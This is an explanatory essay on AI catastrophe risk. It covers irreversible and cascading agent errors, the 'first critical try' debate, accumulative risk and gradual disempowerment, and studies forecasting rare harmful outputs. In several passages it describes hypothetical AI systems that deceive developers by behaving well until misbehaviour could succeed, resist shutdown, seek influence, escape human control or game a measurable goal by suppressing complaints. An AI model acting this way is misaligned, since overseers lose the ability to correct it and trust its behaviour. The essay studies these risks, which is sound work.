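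A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), explains why trial and error fails here. A learner faces two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It can't tell them apart in advance, and it can't go back after trying one. Some standard measures of regret would count a learner that chose wrongly as a success, because they only measure whether it did as well as possible after that choice.

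The follow-up proves that a learner with a mentor can avoid disaster and still earn high rewards, but in complicated environments the guarantee improves very slowly as the learner makes more decisions. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, halving the limit on average regret takes about four million times as many decisions. The approach also depends on a mentor who knows the answer and can give it in time. A surgeon supervising a surgical robot might be able to do that, but nobody can approve the decisions of a system that acts every few milliseconds.

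### How much harm a single error can do

The stakes of a decision depend largely on what the system can reach, whether anyone can undo the action, how fast it takes effect, and how many copies of the system act alike.

Regulators already consider whether an AI agent's actions can be reversed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, assesses an agent's risk using factors that include the scope of its actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy. It distinguishes agents that can only read data from those that can also change it, and agents confined to a *sandbox*, an environment that cannot affect any other system, from those with access to a company's internal systems or to outside services.

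The four factors give different results for a chatbot, an agent that can change a company's records, and a system that sets how much electricity a region's power stations generate.

| | Chatbot | Agent with write access to records | Electricity dispatch system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | The choices of one user at a time | The company's databases and whatever depends on them | The power supply of a whole region |
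| Whether anyone can undo it | Usually, but not a fatal dose | Yes, if there are backups the agent can't delete | Power can return within hours or days, but deaths are permanent |
| How fast it takes effect | When the user acts on the advice | Seconds | Seconds |
| How many copies act alike | Millions of conversations | Every company that uses the same agent | Perhaps only one |

The chatbot does most of its harm by repeating an error. Each user has time to doubt the answer or ask a pharmacist, and a patch protects everyone who hasn't yet acted on the answer. Apart from the rare fatal answer, this case is close to Christiano's low-stakes setting.

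Whether an AI agent's error is manageable or disastrous can depend on an ordinary precaution, such as keeping a separate backup. Suppose an agent mistakenly deletes a company's data, which costs the company $20,000 if it has a separate backup and $2 million if it doesn't. If a faulty update causes the same deletion at 500 companies overnight, the total loss is $10 million with backups and $1 billion without them.

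In the dispatch system, an error in a single copy is enough to cause serious damage. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and a large mismatch can cause equipment to disconnect automatically to prevent damage. If a region that uses 10,000 megawatts loses power for a day, and each undelivered megawatt-hour costs users $5,000, the loss is $1.2 billion. A human cannot check every instruction within seconds, so the protection has to be automatic, for example a separate program that rejects any instruction outside fixed limits.

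Operators can therefore limit, to some extent, how much damage an error can do. They can withdraw permissions, keep backups where the agent can't reach them, delay every deletion by an hour, or send an update to 1% of copies first. IMDA recommends gradual rollouts and human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Approval is a weak safeguard if reviewers approve everything within seconds, and IMDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It suggests monitoring how often and how quickly reviewers overrule the agent.

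Few of the actions AI agents take seem to be irreversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, examined 998,481 individual actions by customers' agents, such as running code or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

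These figures measure frequency, not severity. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic's example of one is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent but rarely does serious harm. A single deleted database could do more harm than all the emails. Anthropic also had to use Claude to classify each action in isolation, so it could have missed a series of reversible steps that together did permanent harm. Humans were involved in 67% of actions for complicated work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks.

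### Errors that spread

The $10 million limit holds only if the first error doesn't cause others elsewhere, and some errors do. One agent can pass a malicious instruction to another in a message, and a false record can spread to every database that copies it. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists cascading failures among agents that interact unpredictably as a risk.

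Suppose an error starts in one system and the number of affected systems doubles every two hours. If a patch stops the spread after 24 hours, the number has doubled 12 times, to 4,096. If the patch comes after 6 hours, the number has doubled three times, to 8. At $10,000 per system, repairs cost about $41 million with the slower response and $80,000 with the faster one.

When errors arrive at a steady rate, halving the response time halves the harm. If the number of affected systems instead starts at one and doubles every two hours, halving the response time reduces that number to its square root. Responding in 12 hours rather than 24 would mean 64 affected systems instead of 4,096. Even a two-hour delay doubles the harm, until few systems are left to affect.

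Operators can also stop a cascade by repairing systems one at a time, if they are quick enough. The cascade dies out if β, the average number of others that each affected system affects in Nagaraj and Lee's model, stays below 1. With repairs,

β = (new systems affected per hour by each affected system) × (average hours until repair)

Doubling every two hours means that each affected system affects about 0.35 others per hour. The outbreak therefore dies out if repairs take less than about 2.9 hours on average, including the time to notice the problem. With two-hour repairs, each affected system affects an average of 0.69 others before it is repaired (β = 0.69), and an outbreak reaches about three systems on average. With four-hour repairs, β is 1.4 and the outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of vulnerable systems. Slowing the spread works equally well. If a limit on messages between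 agents halved the rate, operators would have an average of about 5.8 hours for each repair.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the high-stakes argument to humanity as a whole. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people must align AI correctly on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if misaligned. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure on that try. In the formula, *s* is then everything people have, and *k* no longer matters.

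That alone doesn't show that the attempt will fail. Yudkowsky adds several reasons to think that lessons from weaker systems won't be enough:

- Developers can't train a system on examples of lethal behavior, so its good behavior has to carry over from safe conditions to very different, dangerous ones.
- Some problems may not appear in weaker systems at all, or may return after a patch seemed to fix them.
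- A sufficiently capable system might behave well in order to deceive its developers.
- Events may move too fast for people to react. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that the critical try has to succeed but thinks people can learn a lot before it. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study deception in systems too weak to do much damage. He also expects no sudden leap from safe to dangerous intelligence, because developers will keep training systems as their abilities gradually increase. But companies can probably build profitable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions,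 but less so for science.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that critical tries are common and often harmless. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water couldn't learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first attempt, including the moon landing, after practising on similar tasks with lower stakes.

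Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. A critical try requires AI that could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. One system might have that power alone, several might have it if they coordinated, or many might bring about the same result by seeking power separately. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single system from ever having that power. Groups are harder to guard against, because people may need some powerful AI systems to restrain others. If two agents escape human control six months apart, people may recover from the first escape before the second, but they might not if the escapes are a few days apart.

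The disagreement is about whether weaker systems resemble the first dangerous one closely enough for a long run of trials without a failure to be reassuring. Gradual development makes each new system more like the last, which supports Christiano's reply for ordinary faults such as misread instructions. The reply is weaker for a system that behaves well only because misbehaving wouldn't yet succeed. Its record would look perfect until its situation changed, and gradual training would not necessarily reveal why it was behaving well. Carlsmith regards this possibility as particularly important but doesn't try to settle it.

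### Harm in pieces too small to understand

Christiano warns that AI could be very dangerous even if every decision were low-stakes. In a world with so many safeguards that any big change to government or infrastructure had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, no AI system could seize power suddenly. But if people couldn't understand what the systems were doing, the situation could deteriorate one piece at a time, and people could gradually lose their influence over it.

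The formula doesn't prevent this, because it works only if someone can tell good outcomes from bad ones. Suppose an AI system makes a million purchasing decisions a day for a government, and each wastes $1 in a way that no auditor can detect. The stakes of each decision are tiny, but the loss is $365 million a year. The correction delay is endless because nobody knows there is anything to correct. If auditors mistake the wasteful purchases for good ones, retraining could even teach the system to make more of them.

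## Sudden and gradual routes to catastrophe

A government could survive wasting $365 million a year, but many small harms like this could together weaken a society until it collapses. Kasirzadeh calls this *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to absorb shocks until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. *Decisive* risk is the possibility of one abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

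Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which minor emissions of greenhouse gas add up to a large total. Other researchers have taken up the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, lists mass unemployment, concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge as accumulative risks.

### What each hypothesis assumes

The usual example of decisive risk is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people tell a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system resists being switched off, because that would stop production, and takes over the resources that people need to live. Kasirzadeh finds that stories like this one assume that the harm has a single source, that this source can reach practically every part of society, and that its growth feeds itself unchecked. For example, more computing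 power makes the system more capable, which lets it obtain even more.

Accumulative risk starts with many AI systems, each disrupting a few institutions. The disruptions spread through the connections between the economy, politics and the military, and amplify one another where they meet. Meanwhile, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to worsen the existing ones.

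Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its parts:

- **Manipulation:** deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity:** criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens.
- **Surveillance and erosion of Trust:** people censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching.
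- **Economic destabilization:** automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.
- **Rights infringement:** governments and companies use AI to profile people unfairly.

In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of one another to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

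The scenario is only partly a case of small failures adding up. Engineered pathogens and a blackout across three continents would be disasters in any society. The attackers also intend the harm, so the trigger is a misuse of AI rather than a failure of it. The earlier disruptions explain why nobody manages to restore order after the blackout.

### A slow ending and an abrupt one

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow decline that could turn into a sudden collapse. The decline begins because machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. An AI system trained to reduce reports might at first prevent crime, but eventually it could reduce them further by suppressing complaints and hiding information.

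At first people notice such problems and patch them by choosing better measures. As the systems become more complicated, people need AI to make these patches, and they have to train that AI on measurable goals too. People really do get richer for a while, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether things are going well. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

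The sudden route involves AI systems that seek influence. Training could accidentally favour these systems, since performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They would behave helpfully at first, although one might occasionally fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually society would depend too heavily on automation to recover if many systems failed together.

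A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might cause a few AI systems to misbehave. Their failures would make conditions less familiar to the remaining systems, causing more of them to fail in a cascade. People can clean up after an ordinary industrial accident, but after this cascade they would still face influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to remove.

*What failure looks like* also argues that if developers fix small failures promptly, there may be no medium-sized failure to serve as a warning. In Pinter's model of AI incidents, by contrast, preventing small incidents reduces the chance of a large common loss. Which is right depends on what the fix does. Withdrawing an agent's permission to delete files removes a danger, but training an influence-seeking system not to misbehave in detectable ways might only hide the danger.

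### Disempowerment without a failure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system malfunctioned or sought power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people. In the United States, about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

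If AI did this work instead, companies and governments would have less reason to keep people content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison gives the argument some historical support, but Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so the need for taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps a government accountable.

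Each step towards disempowerment could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company replaces staff with cheaper AI, its competitors have to follow, and young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. Remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies to support the unemployed, those people come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People might be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

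None of this requires a failure, because every system might do exactly what its operator asked. The danger could therefore grow while the record of AI incidents stayed empty, and a calculation of expected loss based on the chance of an error would give zero. Christiano's limit on harm from low-stakes decisions would not help either, because the systems would already be doing what their operators wanted.

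*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a gradual loss of control that involves many AI systems and no single defining event. Much of the protection against such a loss would have to come from how society integrates AI and provides for people who lose their jobs.

### Social media as a precedent

Social media may be the closest example of technology whose harms accumulate through daily use. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety researchers neglect such harms because they focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents. In the paper's example, a user keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each sympathetic reply could pass a safety check, but together they might make it harder for the user to consider other explanations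 for the disagreement.

They write that accumulation is "more than a count of small failures." Repetition can make a claim seem more credible, and a request can become more persuasive once the user trusts the chatbot. Details a user shared for separate purposes can reveal much more when combined. The order of events also matters, and a later reply can undo the effect of an earlier one.

When failures do additional harm in combination, multiplying the number of failures by an average harm per failure can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose each private detail that a chatbot stores does $1 of harm alone, and each pair of details does another $0.10 of harm. Ten details do $14.50 of harm, or $1.45 each. A thousand details form 499,500 pairs and do about $51,000 of harm, or $51 each. Multiplying the harm from ten details by a hundred would therefore underestimate the total by a factor of about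 35.

The evidence Li and colleagues review is mixed. One study of social media found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again, which is the kind of feedback loop their argument depends on. Another found that the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest.

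Studies of chatbots have been short. In one four-week trial, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have been struggling already. A three-week study did find that an overly agreeable AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social lives.

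Li and colleagues use the comparison to identify mechanisms to investigate, not to prove that AI has the same effects. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, are less cautious. They contrast a sudden blackout in an AI-run power grid with the slow erosion of society by social media, and they say social media leads to consistently increasing polarization. Even if they are right about polarization, billions of people have used social media for more than a decade without a collapse. A slow harm can continue for a long time, or level off, without ending in catastrophe.

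### How far disruption falls short of extinction

Arguments about catastrophe often move from serious disruption to the end of humanity without explaining the steps between. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilization that survivors can never reverse, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. A disaster could kill billions without causing extinction, because people live all over the world and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. A collapse that lasted for centuries might still not be permanent.

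One proposed pathway to catastrophe has six steps. A dangerous AI process has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, a catastrophe follows, efforts to preserve or rebuild society fail, and the result is permanent. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 1.6% chance once the process began.

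Sienicki and Sienicki also separate permanent outcomes that involve a catastrophe from those that don't:

chance of a permanent outcome = (chance of a catastrophe) × (chance that its outcome is permanent) + (chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

They do not estimate any of these numbers, but invented ones show why the last term matters. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and then a 1% chance of being permanent, it adds 0.1% to the total risk. If gradual disempowerment without any catastrophe has a 0.5% chance, it adds five times as much. A gradual route can be the larger danger if it is less likely to provoke a recovery.

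Kasirzadeh's scenario is weakest in explaining why a catastrophe would be permanent. She responds to the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. She cites COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but economies and supply chains largely recovered. The scenario needs another reason why survivors could never rebuild.

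### Whether slow harms leave time to respond

A harm that takes decades to develop gives people decades to notice it and act. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kasirzadeh as well as Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide towards disaster with little opposition. In their accounts, feedback only makes matters worse. For example, when citizens in Kasirzadeh's analysis resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it.

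People have often fought back against disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects such conflicts to send countries along different paths, and thinks fear of advanced AI could change how it develops before it arrives.

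These examples of resistance don't show that it succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. A violent conflict over AI might even trigger the collapse of an already weakened society.

Slow harms also lack a clear moment for action. Li and colleagues give three reasons: no single event attracts attention, other causes could explain the same changes, and researchers have to decide what to measure and for how long. A deleted database has none of these problems, because the loss is obvious and the logs usually show the cause.

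Even people who recognize a slow harm may no longer be able to stop it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. Together these would be much more powerful than humans, who would have no other way to get the work done. Kulveit and colleagues add that a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind countries that didn't.

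Time to respond is therefore most useful early, while people still have alternatives. A hospital that adopted an AI scheduling system last year can probably return to its old methods. After 20 years, the staff who knew those methods may have retired. The objection to accumulative risk holds only if people usually recognize a harm before they depend on its source.

### Why accidents may not prompt a response

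The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive powerful AI. Technical obstacles might prevent dangerous systems, societies might ban them, the systems might have harmless goals, or people might reliably detect and disable the harmful ones. They think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban.

In a reply titled *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh argues that the original paper's analysis fits decisive risk much better than accumulative risk. A technical limit that prevents superintelligence removes any danger from superintelligence, but any danger from using ordinary AI throughout the economy and government remains after progress stops.

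Accidents may also fail to serve as warnings. Vredenburgh's example is the financial system before the 2008 crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until its reserves fell too low, so a regulator who waited for an accident before acting would have acted too late.

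After the crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which calculate whether a bank could survive a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants similar tests of how vulnerable social systems are to AI, which would measure their resilience directly, before a failure occurs.

The precautionary principle is a less reliable alternative, because its implications depend on how many decisions one considers together. Suppose each new use of AI adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. A regulator who considers each use separately would approve it, since the benefits are large and the risk is tiny. After 10,000 approvals, the total risk is about 1%. Vredenburgh points out that the principle does not specify whether to assess uses separately or together, and doubts that politicians will assess them together.

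Deliberately waiting for an accident also has moral problems. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope that an accident would lead to a ban would be using the victims as a means to an end. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change public opinion but not so bad that humanity couldn't recover.

### Whether a trigger makes it a single event

An accumulative collapse still begins with a particular event, such as the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Under a definition that requires a single decisive event, like Toby Ord's, the attack could count as the catastrophe and the earlier disruptions as background.

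Restoring resilience could have prevented the collapse if a healthier society would have recovered from the same attack after, for example, a week of blackouts. If the attack would have destroyed any society, stopping it was the only protection.

In a simple model, a society collapses whenever a shock exceeds its resilience. At first it can withstand a shock 20 times the average size, but then its resilience halves, to 10 times the average.

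| Distribution of shocks | Chance that a shock causes collapse, before | After resilience halves |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 1 in 465 | 1 in 164 |

If shock sizes follow an exponential distribution, the loss of resilience makes collapse 22,000 times as likely, so nearly all the danger comes from gradual weakening. If they follow a heavy-tailed distribution, collapse becomes only 2.8 times as likely, because an enormous shock was already a serious threat to the healthy society. Which hypothesis is right therefore depends partly on how heavy-tailed AI-related shocks are, which nobody knows.

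The objection does not apply to gradual disempowerment, which requires no trigger. In a similar case in Christiano's essay, military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They may have lost control years before they found out.

### Whether anyone has measured the links

The most damaging criticism of accumulative risk is that its causal links are asserted rather than measured. Kasirzadeh largely concedes this. There is no established way to tell when disruptions are approaching a critical threshold, map how they affect one another, or calculate their combined probability. She calls for computer simulations and monitoring across many sectors.

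Simulations would make the assumptions explicit, but they could not replace measurements. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of compromised agents, a slightly higher rate of spread can turn a small outbreak into a large one. Nobody has measured precisely enough how much disinformation weakens the response to a blackout, or how much unemployment increases disinformation, so a simulation could produce either collapse or recovery from equally plausible numbers.

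Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. Neither kind of catastrophe has happened, so the lack of direct evidence counts against both. But this doesn't make them equally likely, and it doesn't support calling either one the larger danger.

### What would count as evidence

Some observations would still favour one account over another, even without a catastrophe.

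| | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive risk | Dangerous abilities appear suddenly, or one system gains control over many sectors | Abilities grow gradually, and people contain each failure before it spreads |
| Accumulative risk | Shocks of similar size do more damage and take longer to repair as AI use grows | Recovery becomes faster, and failures stay within one sector |
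| Gradual disempowerment | AI makes most major decisions, and voters and consumers lose influence over the results | People regularly take decisions back from AI at little cost |

A long period without a large failure would do little to show which of the three accounts is right, because all three allow for such a period. Comparing recoveries from similar shocks is more informative. If a regional power failure took six hours to repair in one year and a similar failure took three days five years later, resilience would probably have fallen. Investigators would still have to find out whether AI was the cause or whether, for example, the equipment had aged.

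Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking gradual disempowerment through labour's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. They acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Wages could, for example, fall to 30% of GDP in a country where citizens owned the AI companies and still controlled their government. A better sign of disempowerment would be that elections, strikes and boycotts no longer changed what governments and companies did.

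## Experiments on rare, repeated and shared errors

Researchers can measure in a laboratory how often a model produces a very rare output, whether it repeats the same mistake, and whether different models make the same mistakes, but they can't reproduce the gradual disempowerment of a country. Errors in these experiments harm nobody, so the results are better evidence about frequency and correlation than about severity.

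### Errors too rare for an ordinary test

Before releasing a model, a developer might test it on 1,000 questions. If one question in 100,000 draws a dangerous answer, the test has a 99% chance of missing the problem, but a billion questions from users would draw about 10,000 dangerous answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such answers from a test that produces none.

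A language model can answer the same question differently each time. An ordinary test records only one answer per question, so it may record refusals both for a question that has no chance of drawing a dangerous answer and for one that has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it draws the unwanted behavior.

The forecast then takes four steps:

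1. Measure the elicitation probability of every test question and keep the ten highest. In a test of 1,000 questions, these run from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000.
2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of their rarity and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of questions that users will ask.

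The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this scale.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in 100 million among 100 questions and one in 10,000 among 1,000 questions. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If we extend the trend in a straight line, the number of zeros halves again with every tenfold increase in questions, so the forecast is one in 100 for 10,000 questions and one in 10 for 100,000.

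The simpler alternative assumes a log-normal distribution, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to the scores of all test questions. Typical questions then determine the forecast for the most dangerous ones.

Jones and colleagues compared the two methods on computer-generated questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

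| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer, from a test of 1,000 questions | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these misses probably mattered little, because the probabilities were tiny. A forecast of one in a trillion instead of one in a billion is a thousandfold error but would not change anyone's decision.

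The direction of the error also matters because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

The advantage was smaller in an experiment on misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under many sets of instructions and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice. Their average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts are most useful when no test has yet made the misaligned choice more likely than not. In those cases, their error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

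These experiments extended the forecasts to at most 1,000 times as many questions as the test contained. The forecast line is based on only ten points, and going from 1,000 questions to a billion means extending it a million times beyond the data. The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of question as the test, but people who want dangerous answers will change their questions when the first ones fail.

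### The same question, 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, 10,000 times each, without any tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests in a single attempt, but over 10,000 attempts it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Even for Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious model, the share of requests answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

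A request counts toward the 74% even if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, so the figure doesn't imply that most answers were harmful. But a person determined to get an answer can keep asking, and a widely used model may receive the same request from thousands of people.

Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer.

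The shortcut needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. With 500 answers, it can estimate a probability of a harmful answer of around one in 10,000. At that rate, there is a 95% chance that 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones.

However, Angell and colleagues also found that harmless changes in a request's wording could raise or lower the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what users will see. Like Jones and colleagues, they use extreme value theory to make predictions for new requests from the estimates for many old ones.

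Both studies forecast how often a model produces a certain kind of text. Angell and colleagues include a request for help writing a fraudulent email, and they count a harmful answer to it the same as a harmful answer to any other request. To compare one large failure with many small ones, a developer would also need to forecast the harm done by each answer, which neither study does.

### Random and systematic errors

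A rare error may be a fluke, or it may be a fault that recurs whenever someone asks the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. *Variance* is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance *error incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

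Suppose the correct interval between doses of a painkiller is six hours, and three chatbots answer the question many times.

| Chatbot's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 hours | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 hours half the time, 6 hours half the time | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 hours half the time, 8 hours half the time | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The chatbot that always answers 4 hours misleads every user in the same way, so its failures are perfectly correlated, and one patch could fix them all. The chatbot that alternates between 4 and 8 hours has the same total error, but it leads some users to take too much of the drug and others too little. The number of users it harms is easier to predict, though the developer may have no single wrong fact to correct.

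Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On every kind of task, error incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

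Harder questions take longer to answer, so difficulty might explain this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split answers to the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer half had much higher error incoherence, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

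Combining several answers reduces random errors. With o4-mini on science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers combined, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. If variance made up 90% of the original error, combining 32 answers would remove about 87% of the error, and most of what remained would be bias. This method requires combining the answers before anyone acts on them, so it can't correct an action that has already done irreversible damage, such as deleting a database.

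### The forecast of "industrial accidents"

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In a blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

The meltdown shows that a random error can be large. Variance measures how much results differ between attempts, and a system can do enormous damage in one attempt and none in the next. The size of the loss depends on what the system controls.

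Randomness affects how losses are spread over time. If an agent deletes hospital records at random, the hospitals lose their data on different nights. A systematic fault could delete every hospital's records on the same night, which is much harder to insure against even if the expected loss is the same.

Critics have objected to the word "incoherence". A model that answers "C" to every multiple-choice question scores 0 for incoherence, although nobody would call it coherent. A model that makes one error in a million can score 1 if those errors are random. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues explain that the measure describes the type of error, not its frequency.

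A second objection is that the main result is unsurprising. Longer tasks give a model more chances to slip, so the random share of its errors would grow even if its tendency to pursue a wrong goal stayed the same. Comparing long and short answers to the same question shows that difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, but it doesn't rule out accumulated slips. Hägele and colleagues themselves expect variance to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects it.

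The forecast is less certain than the measurements behind it. A system that behaved well only when misbehavior could not succeed would show no bias on these tests. Hägele and colleagues also think that none of their tasks meaningfully trained or tested models on a badly chosen goal. They worry that if developers choose a bad goal, bias would come to dominate as models improve. The police system in Christiano's essay would fail in this systematic way, since it learns to suppress complaints because its goal is fewer reported crimes.

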